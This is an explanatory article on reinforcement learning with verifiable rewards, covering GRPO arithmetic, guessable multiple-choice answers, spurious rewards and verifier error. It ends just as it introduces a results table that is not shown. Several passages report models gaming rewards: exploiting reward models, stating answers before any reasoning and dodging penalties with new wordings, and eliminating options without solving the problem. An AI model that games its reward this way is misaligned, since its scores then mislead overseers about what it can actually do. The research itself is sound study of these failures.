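# Guessable answers and spurious rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

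## How a checked answer becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a question, the program compares each final answer with a stored correct one, and a learning algorithm then makes matching attempts more likely and the others less likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, states that RLVR is now the basis of most open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

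A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, until it predicts the next token well over a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned a good deal of mathematics, but developers have not yet trained it to answer questions. Post-training is all the training that follows. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and gets a numerical reward for each.

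In the older kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced that network with a function that returns a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and zero otherwise, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They applied it to versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 as the last stage of training, after fine-tuning and preference tuning. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this stage brought modest gains, raising the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 84.3% to 87.6% and the average over the whole evaluation suite from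 64.4 to 64.8.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made RLVR famous with a more radical recipe, which skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its working and answer inside the required tags. The researchers placed no constraint on the reasoning. They ruled out neural reward models for these tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such reward models.

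That training gave the model no worked solutions. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* points to pretraining as the source of the solutions the model produced. The base model's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the model could already generate plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

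### Eight attempts at one question

A training question might ask for the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5. The answer is 1, because 7 leaves remainder 2, $2^4 = 16$ leaves remainder 1, and 100 is a multiple of 4. The training software has the model answer the question, say, eight times. Each complete response, from the first line of working to the final answer, is called a rollout. The eight rollouts differ because the model draws its tokens at random. Guo and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per question, for 32 questions at each training step.

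A program called the verifier then checks the response and issues the reward. The prompt specifies a fixed place for the final answer, such as a box. The verifier extracts whatever is there, compares it with the reference answer, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The rest of the response has no effect on the reward. Proofs don't fit this scheme, and DeepSeek left them out of its mathematics training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

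Even short answers can be hard to check, because the same number can be written as different strings, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. On mathematics, rule-based checkers reject a fair number of correct answers, but at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. So when such a verifier returns 1, the final answer is almost certainly right, though the model may not have reached it by sound reasoning.

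Suppose three of the eight rollouts end in 1 and the other five end in something else. Most of the work on RLVR turns such rewards into an update with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The older algorithm PPO, which Lambert and colleagues used, trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and takes the group's own average as the yardstick. Write $\bar r$ for the average reward in a group of $G$ rollouts and $s$ for the standard deviation of those rewards. A rollout $i$ that earned the reward $r_i$ then has the advantage

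$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Here the mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each correct rollout gets $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx +1.29$ and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx -0.77$. The three positive advantages and the five negative ones sum to zero, as they must in any group. The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

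| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

A lone success gets a much larger push than a success in an evenly split group, partly because of the division by the standard deviation. Without it, the pushes would be 0.875 and 0.5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the trade-off. The division favors questions on which nearly all the rollouts agree, so some researchers propose dropping it. But dropping it also reduces the weight of questions that the model almost always fails, which may be the ones it can learn the most from.

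The advantage then sets the direction and size of the change. At the first step after sampling, the reward part of the update moves the model's parameters $\theta$ along

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^{(i)} \mid h_t^{(i)}),$$

where $y_t^{(i)}$ is the $t$-th token of rollout $i$, $h_t^{(i)}$ is the text before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for that token. In words, every token of a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more probable in its context, and every token of a rollout with a negative advantage becomes less probable. Two brakes limit the movement: a clipping rule, which stops the update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time, and often a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

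When all eight rollouts get the same reward, whether all are right or all are wrong, each reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the group contributes nothing (apart from that penalty, if the developers use one). Uniform groups are common. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time, or 5% of the time, produces a uniform group of eight about two times in three. The GRPO variant DAPO filters such groups out. In RLVR, the model therefore learns from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and the reward is used only to compare rollouts for the same question.

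### The working goes along with the answer

GRPO's formula for the advantage has no token index, so every token in a response has the same advantage as the whole response. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) state this as a formal remark in *Exploration vs Exploitation*.

The three rollouts that ended in 1 could have reached it in different ways. The first might have used the argument above. The second might have misremembered Fermat's little theorem, taken $2^5$ to leave remainder 1 (it leaves 2), noticed that 100 is a multiple of 5, and concluded that the answer is 1. The third might have written two vague lines about repeating patterns and put 1 in the box. All three receive +1.29 on every token, so the update makes the false version of Fermat's theorem more probable in that context, just as it does the valid argument. Conversely, a rollout with the right method and a slip in its last line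 gets −0.77 on every token, including those in the sound steps.

Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the hope that, through trial and reward, the model will learn the intermediate steps a problem requires. The arithmetic of the group supports this hope. If all eight rollouts open with the same line, that line gets three pushes of +1.29 and five of −0.77, which cancel. Only what differs between the accepted and rejected rollouts changes in probability. Over many questions, a valid method should appear more often among the accepted rollouts than an invalid one. For example, the false theorem happens to work for the exponent 100 but fails for the exponent 5.

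This argument is about averages, and it holds only if valid reasoning is what separates accepted rollouts from rejected ones. Other factors can separate them too, such as a habit of formatting answers so the verifier can parse them, or a good sense of which answers are likely.

### Benchmarks and measures

Most of the evidence on what RLVR teaches comes from scores on a few mathematics benchmarks. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and only 43 are at the easiest level. AMC uses problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, which are contests for US school students. The top scorers qualify for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 benchmarks each contain that year's 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 on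 MATH-500.

The year matters because of contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's earlier training data. A model cannot have memorized questions written after its training data ended. Developers try to remove older benchmark material, with limited success. DeepSeek deleted about six million texts from its mathematics pretraining data because they shared a ten-token sequence with an evaluation question or solution. In the DeepSeek-R1 supplement, the company acknowledges that this kind of matching misses paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may still be contaminated.

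Accuracy is the share of sampled responses whose final answer is correct, averaged over the questions. Many papers call it pass@1. On small benchmarks, researchers sample each question repeatedly to reduce noise in this average; DeepSeek drew 64 responses per question for AIME. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses has the correct final answer. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries is correct is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

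Accuracy and pass@k can rank models in opposite orders. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the others has an accuracy of 50% and a pass@16 of 50%. A model that solves every question 30% of the time has an accuracy of 30% and a pass@16 of 99.7%. Training that turned the second model into the first would raise accuracy but leave the model unable to solve half the questions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, describe an ongoing debate over whether RLVR improves reasoning or only makes the sampling of good answers more efficient. Pass@k is one of the main measures used in that debate, but like accuracy it checks only final answers, so lucky guesses count as successes. Sixteen blind guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99% of the time.

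### Two puzzles and an ambiguous phrase

Two observations cast doubt on whether a rising score means better reasoning. First, an accepted answer may be a guess. The training data for DeepSeek-R1 included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a random guess would earn the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. Second, benchmark scores can rise even when the reward carries no information about correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewards assigned at random raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi list the cause among the field's open disagreements, and new experiments on it, such as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), were still appearing in October 2026.

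From here on, "spurious reward" means a whole reward rule that has little, no or negative correlation with the correct answer. Shao and colleagues use the phrase this way, and Chen and colleagues similarly use it for feedback that doesn't align with the true reward. It does not refer to the undeserved point that a lucky guess receives. Examples of spurious rewards are a random reward (1 or 0 by chance, whatever the response), a format reward (for an answer in the required form, right or wrong) and an incorrect-label reward (for matching an answer known to be wrong). The ordinary rule, which rewards matching the correct answer, is the ground-truth reward.

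A chance-correct answer is a correct final answer that the model reached by guessing, by elimination or through faulty steps. Gupta and Joshi would count a correct answer with flawed steps as a "false positive" when the designer meant to reward valid reasoning, but the term also covers wrong answers that a verifier accepts by mistake.

On a four-option question with a ground-truth reward, a blind guess earns 1 a quarter of the time and sound reasoning earns 1 nearly always. Sound reasoning therefore earns more on average, and training can favor it. With a random reward, guessing and sound reasoning earn 1 equally often.

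## What the update does when a guess can be correct

With a ground-truth reward, how strongly GRPO favors sound reasoning over guessing depends on the gap between their success rates.

### Two ways to earn the reward

Sort a model's possible rollouts for one question into those with sound reasoning and those without. Let $c$ be the share with sound reasoning, $a$ the probability that such a rollout ends in an accepted answer, and $b$ the same probability for the rest. The number $b$ is the guess rate. Even sound reasoning can end in a slip or in notation that the verifier fails to parse, so $a$ may be below 1. The average reward is then

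$$\mu = ca + (1-c)\,b,$$

where the second term comes entirely from chance-correct answers. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split the reward on multiple-choice questions in the same way.

In a large group, the observed mean is close to $\mu$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. A rollout with sound reasoning earns $a$ on average, which is $(1-c)(a-b)$ above the mean. A rollout without it earns $b$, which is $c(a-b)$ below the mean. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives the expected advantages:

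$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-c)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = -\frac{c\,(a-b)}{\sigma}.$$

If $a$ exceeds $b$, the update on average makes sound reasoning more probable and everything else less probable. Each correct guess still gets a positive advantage, but the negative advantages of incorrect guesses outweigh it on average. The expected advantages of sound reasoning and guessing differ by $(a-b)/\sigma$, which shrinks to zero as $b$ rises toward $a$.

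The algebra doesn't depend on what "sound" means, so it also applies when comparing rollouts that attempt a derivation with rollouts that guess, or long rollouts with short ones. In each case, the update raises the probability of whichever kind succeeds more often.

Wen and colleagues prove the result for GRPO. They assume that correct reasoning leads to the correct answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, that the rewards within the group differ, and that the group is large. They conclude that the probability of correct reasoning rises with each update. The group needs to be large mainly for the exact formula to hold. In a small group with differing rewards, accepted rollouts still have positive advantages and rejected ones have negative advantages, so the direction of the update stays the same.

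The theorem depends mostly on its first assumption, which Wen and colleagues call the Logic Prior. This is a claim about the model, which they base on the belief that pretraining has already supplied enough knowledge and logic. The theorem also treats one question in isolation, whereas a real update changes parameters that all responses share. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives no guarantee for new questions, and for those they rely on separate pass@k measurements.

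Wen and colleagues also note that GRPO reinforces a mistaken belief from pretraining if that belief regularly leads to accepted answers. They suspect that this is why the model that DeepSeek trained without fine-tuning produced output that was hard to read and mixed languages. GRPO can also stop correcting bad working too early, because a group in which every answer is right gives no update. When Wen and colleagues reran a published training recipe for 400 steps, the model came to answer most of the training questions correctly almost every time. On those questions, the median share of correct answers with sound working was still only about 0.7.

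### Guesses as verifier errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, arrive at the same difference from another direction. They ask how much verifier error RLVR can tolerate, and summarize a verifier by

$$J = 1 - (\text{false-positive rate}) - (\text{false-negative rate}).$$

The expected advantages of good and bad responses then differ by $J/\sigma$. If "good" means soundly reasoned, the false-positive rate is $b$, the share of guesses that are accepted, and the false-negative rate is $1-a$, the share of sound solutions whose answers are rejected. This gives $J = 1 - b - (1-a) = a - b$. A perfectly accurate answer checker can therefore be a noisy measure of reasoning. On a four-option question, its $J$ is at most 0.75 if unsound responses pick at random, because a quarter of them are accepted.

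In the idealized model of Rad and colleagues, good responses take over during training if $J$ is positive, bad ones take over if it is negative, and the probabilities merely drift if it is zero. The size of a positive $J$ affects only the speed, so in this model training on guessable questions still leads to good responses, but more slowly. At $J = 0.5$, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

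That conclusion is a little too optimistic for GRPO with the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that under random verifier errors, training still improves on the reference model but settles at a strictly lower accuracy than with clean rewards. Errors weaken the push from the reward but not the pull of the penalty, so the two balance closer to the starting point. A model that starts out guessing would therefore keep more of its guessing than it would with clean rewards.

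Errors in program tests are not guesses, but they enter the update in the same way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on natural errors of this kind. The researchers trained three model families with tests that accept some wrong programs but still separate right from wrong on average, so that $J$ is positive. As the theory predicts, the false positives did not multiply. But they declined in only one family and held steady in the other two, even when the researchers doubled the length of training. Close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs. These were concentrated in certain tasks, which the average does not show.

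### Reasoning against guessing in numbers

Suppose that half of a model's rollouts reason through the question and succeed 70% of the time, while the other half guess blindly among four options. The average reward is $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.475$, and the standard deviation is 0.499. An accepted rollout has an advantage of +1.05 and a rejected one −0.95. The reasoning rollouts have an average advantage of $0.7 \times 1.05 - 0.3 \times 0.95 \approx +0.45$, and the guesses average −0.45.

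An open question with a guess rate of 1% gives a clearer signal. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) estimates roughly this rate for a blind guess at a simple fraction.

| | Two options | Four options | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess rate | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| Average reward | 0.600 | 0.475 | 0.355 |
| Expected advantage of reasoning | +0.20 | +0.45 | +0.72 |
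| Expected advantage of guessing | −0.20 | −0.45 | −0.72 |
| Guesses among accepted rollouts | 42% | 26% | 1.4% |

With four options, the signal is about 62% as strong as on the open question, although a quarter of the accepted rollouts are guesses. With two options, it is 28% as strong.

The comparison gets much worse for multiple choice when reasoning is rare, as it is early in training or on hard questions. If only 5% of the rollouts work the question out, again with 70% success, their expected advantage is +3.18 on the open question and +0.96 on the four-option question. The advantage is large on the open question because almost no other rollouts succeed and GRPO gives rare successes a large weight. On the four-option question, correct guesses raise the average reward, so each success gets less weight, and 87% of the accepted rollouts are guesses.

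### Questions the model cannot solve

Now take a question on which no rollout contains sound reasoning. If the answer is also hard to guess, all eight rollouts in a group usually fail and the group gives no update. If it is easy to guess, some of them succeed. The probability that eight independent guesses have mixed rewards is

$$1 - (1-b)^8 - b^8.$$

This comes to 90% with four options and 99% with two, but only 8% at a guess rate of 1%. A question that would usually leave the model unchanged in an open format therefore changes it nearly every time in a multiple-choice format.

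Suppose two of the eight rollouts guess the right letter. Those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning, phrasing and style the two happened to have. An update like this cannot teach the model to solve the question, because none of the eight rollouts contains a sound solution to reinforce.

A different draw would have put different text before the right letter, so the pushes on the reasoning tend to cancel over many groups, which is the case $J = 0$. But training takes a limited number of steps, and each one moves the parameters. Rad and colleagues compare the randomness of finite groups to genetic drift, the chance changes in gene frequencies in a small population. The typical size of this randomness shrinks only with the square root of the group size. Larger groups don't avoid the problem either, since 16 guesses at a four-option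 question have mixed rewards 99% of the time.

The noise is greatest when successes are few. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that what GRPO learns from success then depends on very few rollouts, often only one. Clipping can reduce the weight of such a rollout but doesn't remove the noise. Wang and colleagues point out that GRPO gives the only correct rollout in a group of 16 an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 for a success in an evenly split group. On a four-option question, it does this even though the group has done worse than chance, since pure guessing should produce four right answers on average.

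Wang and colleagues conclude that this component of the update pushes the model toward guess-like behavior. The expected advantages above support a weaker claim. As long as reasoning succeeds more often than guessing, guessing overall has a negative expected advantage, and lucky guesses weaken the signal and add noise but don't reverse it. When the model can only guess, the noise doesn't favor guessing over reasoning, though it can still damage behavior the model needs on other problems.

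Part of the update does not cancel, because the correct answer to a training question is the same every time the question appears. GRPO therefore makes that answer more probable after any text. If the question appears often enough, the model can learn the answer without learning why it is right. The guess rate for that question then rises toward 1, and the gap $a-b$ closes.

### When guessing gains

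The derivation also shows that the update favors guessing whenever guesses succeed more often than the model's other attempts. Sound reasoning rarely does worse than guessing, but a weak model's attempts at reasoning can. Test writers often build wrong options around common mistakes, so working through the problem may lead the model to one of them. If its attempts succeed 20% of the time and blind guesses 25%, an even mix of the two gives the attempts an expected advantage of −0.06 and the guesses +0.06, a small but consistent push toward guessing.

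Rewarding short outputs can make guessing score higher than reasoning, even for a model that reasons well. If developers subtract a penalty from the reward of each long rollout, guessing has the higher average reward once the penalty exceeds $a-b$. In the 70% example, that threshold is 0.69 on the open question, 0.45 with four options and 0.20 with two. A length limit has a similar effect, because a rollout that is cut off before giving an answer gets no reward. Guessing overtakes reasoning once the limit cuts off 64% of the reasoning rollouts with four options, or 29% with two.

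Ordinary limits may not reach those levels on average. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions to competition problems from a small Qwen model. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 9.6% of the solutions, and a limit of 5,120 tokens cut off 3.2%. However, hard questions need longer working, so the cut-offs mostly affect questions on which the model's reasoning is already fragile. Models can also drop the working without explicit pressure to do so. Guo, Ge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, Med-RLVR, in which a model being trained on medical questions took the shortcut of giving answers directly.

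Guessing can also improve. If option C is correct in 40% of the training questions, a habit of choosing C succeeds 40% of the time. That beats random guessing, and it beats any reasoning that succeeds less often. To allow for such habits, Guo, Ge and colleagues write the guess rate on a question with $n$ options as

$$b = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing and $s$ is the model's preference for the correct option despite flawed reasoning. If a model picks at random half the time and otherwise favors the right one of four options with probability 0.6, its guess rate is 42.5%. Weak distractors raise $s$, because a model can rule them out without solving the problem.

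Gupta and Joshi make a related distinction between random and systematic verifier errors. Given whether a response deserves the reward, a random error doesn't depend on anything else about the response, so a model cannot learn to cause it. A systematic error depends on a feature of the response that the model can learn to produce. A blind guess among well-balanced options behaves like a random error, while a habit of choosing C behaves like a systematic one. Shuffling the options turns a bias toward one position back into a random guess, but it has no effect on a habit that follows the content of the options, such as choosing the longest one. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such shuffling as part of a current training pipeline.

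### What a pass rate measures

Many training pipelines choose questions by pass rate, the share of a model's sampled responses that the verifier accepts. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason for this. They show that the distance between the starting model and the model that would be optimal for the reward and the drift penalty is at least proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate on a question. This bound is largest at $p = 0.5$, so they train only on questions with pass rates in a middle band, such as 0.25 to 0.75 or 0.2 to 0.8. On mathematics problems, this beat unfiltered GRPO with fewer than half the updates.

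The quantity $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the reward, and it does not distinguish luck from skill. Wen and colleagues split the variance into its sources:

$$\sigma^2 = (a-b)^2\,c(1-c) + c\,a(1-a) + (1-c)\,b(1-b).$$

Only the first term reflects the difference between sound and unsound reasoning. In the 70% example, it makes up 52% of the variance on the open question and 20% with four options. On a question the model cannot solve, $c$ is zero and all the variance comes from luck. If such a question has two options, its expected pass rate is 0.5, where the theory of Bae and colleagues predicts the strongest learning signal.

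A filter will therefore let many unsolvable questions through. Bae and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per question, so both of their bands correspond to 4 to 12 successes. Pure guessing falls in that range 60% of the time on a four-option question and 98% of the time on a two-option question. When each guess has a 1% chance of being correct, this happens in about one in 60,000 groups of 16 rollouts.

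Stricter rules help more with open questions than with multiple-choice ones. The pipeline in *Turing LLM Post-Training* keeps a question only if the sample contains at least two successes and two failures. With eight responses, this rule cuts the share of unsolvable questions that pass from 8% to 0.3% for open questions, but only from 90% to 63% for questions with four options.

*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that one undeserved reward distorts a group most when nearly all its answers succeed or nearly all fail. Its method gives no weight to a group whose success rate is within an assumed error rate of 0% or 100%. At an assumed rate of 15%, the method discards groups of eight with one or seven successes, so it keeps the same 63% of groups that guess among four options.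 Assuming 25% would remove more of these guessing groups, but also groups with six successes, many of which contain real solutions.

Guessing also makes questions look easier than they are. If sound reasoning always succeeds and guesses succeed a quarter of the time, a pass rate of 0.5 means that the model reasons soundly in only a third of its rollouts. Selecting questions with pass rates from 0.25 to 0.75 then keeps those that the model solves by sound reasoning between 0% and 67% of the time. TheSFT-style correction $c = (p-b)/(a-b)$ requires knowing the guess rate $b$, and $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of options, can be a poor estimate of it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested a model on about 12,000 legal questions, showing it only the options, in eight different orders. The model never found the right option for 29.3% of the questions and found it all eight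 times for 11.8%. At a true guess rate of 25%, it should have found the right option all eight times for fewer than one question in the whole set.

This error adds to ordinary sampling error, which is already large. Chakma and colleagues labeled questions as hard if the pass rate was at most 10%, and checked whether a repeated evaluation would pick out the same ones. With 8 to 16 rollouts per question, the overlap between two such sets (the questions in both, divided by the questions in either) was only 0.63 to 0.73. They project that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per question. Extra rollouts reduce the sampling error but not the error from guessing. If a model guesses blindly on an unsolvable four-option question, its pass rate over 242 rollouts will still be about 25%.

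Guessing also makes it hard to tell which questions a model cannot solve. Chakma and colleagues tested 218 questions that an earlier procedure had excluded because they never earned a reward in training. The model answered 116 of them correctly at least once in 128 later attempts, which they take as a reason not to call such questions unsolvable. Some of those successes may be guesses, though, since a model with a 1% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt has a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 128 attempts.

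## Training on multiple-choice questions

Developers disagree about whether to use multiple-choice questions in RLVR. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) excluded them, along with true/false questions, because a model can guess the answer and earn the reward for incorrect reasoning. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) rewrote them as fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions so that guessing would no longer work. Other developers trained on multiple-choice questions without changing them and reported large gains.

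Multiple-choice questions are attractive for training because professional and university exams supply many thousands of them with known answers, and a letter is easier to check than a sentence. Adding options can also make a task checkable when it otherwise wouldn't be. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) shows the model two responses to a request and asks which is better, so a program only has to compare the model's answer, A or B, with the stored choice. *Golden Goose* (2026) turned internet text into more than 0.7 million multiple-choice tasks, and training on them restarted progress in models that had stopped improving on standard training data.

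### Gains on medical exams

Much of the evidence for training on these questions comes from medicine. In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained AlphaMed on 19,178 questions from US licensing exams (the MedQA dataset) and Indian medical entrance exams. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and used GRPO with eight rollouts per question. Accuracy rose from 58.72% to 76.19% on the MedQA test and from 13.02% to 22.14% on MedXpertQA, the hardest of their six benchmarks. The 70-billion-parameter version improved from 78.42% to 87.52% on MedQA and from 21.32% to 32.56% on MedXpertQA.

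The trained models wrote out numbered steps, although the reward depended only on the answer letter. This is less surprising given that an instruction-tuned model can already write such steps when asked.

Another result from Liu and colleagues makes it harder to read the gains as better medical reasoning. They sorted the questions by how many of five attempts the starting model got right. After training only on the questions it got right all five times, the model scored higher on MedXpertQA than HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which had been trained on worked solutions written by GPT-4o before its own reinforcement learning. A model has little medicine left to learn from questions it already answers so reliably, and most of its groups of sampled answers to them will have uniform rewards and give no update. Liu and colleagues worry that such scores may not reflect genuine reasoning, and they acknowledge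 that all their benchmarks are closed-ended.

A third source of questions, PubMedQA, did not help. A program had generated its yes/no questions from research abstracts and assigned the answers from negation cues in the text. Doubling the training set from 1,200 to 2,400 questions raised average accuracy from 58.96% to 59.88% with the US exam questions and from 57.41% to 58.76% with the Indian ones, but with PubMedQA it went from 55.71% to 55.58%. The training reward on PubMedQA leveled off after about 20 steps, and adding its questions to the other two sets lowered average accuracy.

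Liu and colleagues blame uninformative questions, but the 50% guess rate or wrong labels could also be responsible. The starting model failed all five attempts on 15.8% of the PubMedQA questions, whereas blind guessing between two answers would fail all five on only 3.1%. This suggests that on many questions the model consistently preferred the answer marked incorrect, and either the model or the label could be wrong. Comparing the three datasets can't separate these explanations, because the datasets differ in several ways at once.

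### Answers that come before the reasoning

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model without instruction tuning, and tracked how its responses changed. They used PPO on the 10,178 MedQA training questions, in a version with more than four options. The model had to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward was 1 for a correct letter, 0 for a wrong letter and −1 for a response in the wrong format.

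Zhang and colleagues describe six stages. In the first three, the model ignored the format, then followed it at great length, then followed it more concisely. In the fourth, the reasoning became drastically shorter and opened with the answer. For example, the model would write that the correct answer was C and then explain why. Because a language model writes from left to right, an explanation that follows the answer cannot have helped to find it. In the fifth stage, the model reasoned step by step again but put the reasoning before the tags. In the last, the reasoning moved back inside the tags, though some responses still stated the answer first.

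Zhang and colleagues tried penalizing the early answers, but the model switched to other wordings that revealed the answer just as early. The larger Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. When the researchers penalized wrong answers, accuracy fell slightly and the shortcut became more common.

They suspect that the small answer space makes this shortcut possible. Blind guessing probably doesn't fully explain it, because a guess among five options is right only 20% of the time, and the update favors short responses only if they receive at least as much reward as long ones. More likely, the model's immediate answer was about as accurate as the one it worked out, since many exam questions depend on recognizing a fact among the options. The penalty for a broken format would then favor short responses, which have fewer places for formatting errors.

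The model improved despite the shortcut. On the MedQA test it matched a model fine-tuned on the same answers, and on 818 health questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, it scored about 8 percentage points higher. But the fine-tuned model had learned to output only the answer, so the two models also differed in whether they wrote any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did not see the self-checking found in mathematics, and the reasoning stayed much shorter than it does there.

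### Removing the options

*Nemotron-CrossThink* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, provides a fairly direct test of ByteDance's remedy. The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of mathematics and general questions, about half of them multiple-choice. They then removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, dropped the ones that made no sense without them, and trained again. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 55.66% after training with the options and 56.87% after training without them, a difference the researchers attribute to the removal of random guessing.

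The results on individual benchmarks are less convincing than the average. Training without options scored higher on four benchmarks and lower on three. More than half of the total gain came from a five-point rise on AMC23, which is two more correct answers out of 40. On the other six benchmarks, the average difference was 0.6 points.

When questions kept their options, a model that had to write only the letter averaged 54.50%, and one that had to write the letter and the full text of the option averaged 53.30%. Requiring the full text doesn't prevent guessing, since the model still picks from the same few options. It does make the verifier reject more correct choices, because the answer had to match exactly and the model got no reward if it changed the wording slightly.

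Akter and colleagues found larger effects when they trained on one dataset at a time. After training on multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the model's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 22.0% on MATH-500 and from 40% to 5% on AMC23. The answer options can't be the only cause of these drops, because training on a synthetic multiple-choice dataset raised MATH-500 accuracy to 54.2%. Training on synthetic open-ended mathematics raised MATH-500 accuracy to 77.2% but lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, from 31.8% to 18.7%.

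That last score is below the 25% expected from blind guessing. A model that had only lost its science knowledge would still score about 25%, so this one was probably no longer answering in the format the test required. A benchmark score can therefore rise or fall because of how well the training format matches the test format, even if the model's reasoning hasn't changed.

### From two options to ten

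Guo, Ge and colleagues isolated the effect of the options by holding the questions fixed. Their formula for the guess rate is $b = (1-\lambda)s + \lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight on random guessing, and $s$ is the model's preference for the right option despite flawed reasoning. More options lower $b$ by reducing $1/n$, and better distractors lower it by reducing $s$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, going from two options to ten lowers $b$ by 0.2, as does lowering $s$ from 0.9 to 0.5.

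There is good evidence that $s$ matters, because models can often eliminate options without doing the intended work. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above random guessing when it could reason only over the options. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) withheld the video from questions about videos, and models still kept about half their accuracy. With direct questioning, they kept 29% after a correction for chance. Shuffling or relabeling the options made little difference, which suggests that the useful clues were in the wording rather than the positions.

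To study the effect of option count, Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and used 8,004 for training and 1,413 for testing. They made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the right answer and drawing distractors at random. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on each version and tested every trained model on all five. They chose Qwen2 over the newer Qwen2.5 because of concerns about contamination. The table gives percent accuracy on the two-option and ten-option tests and the average over all five.

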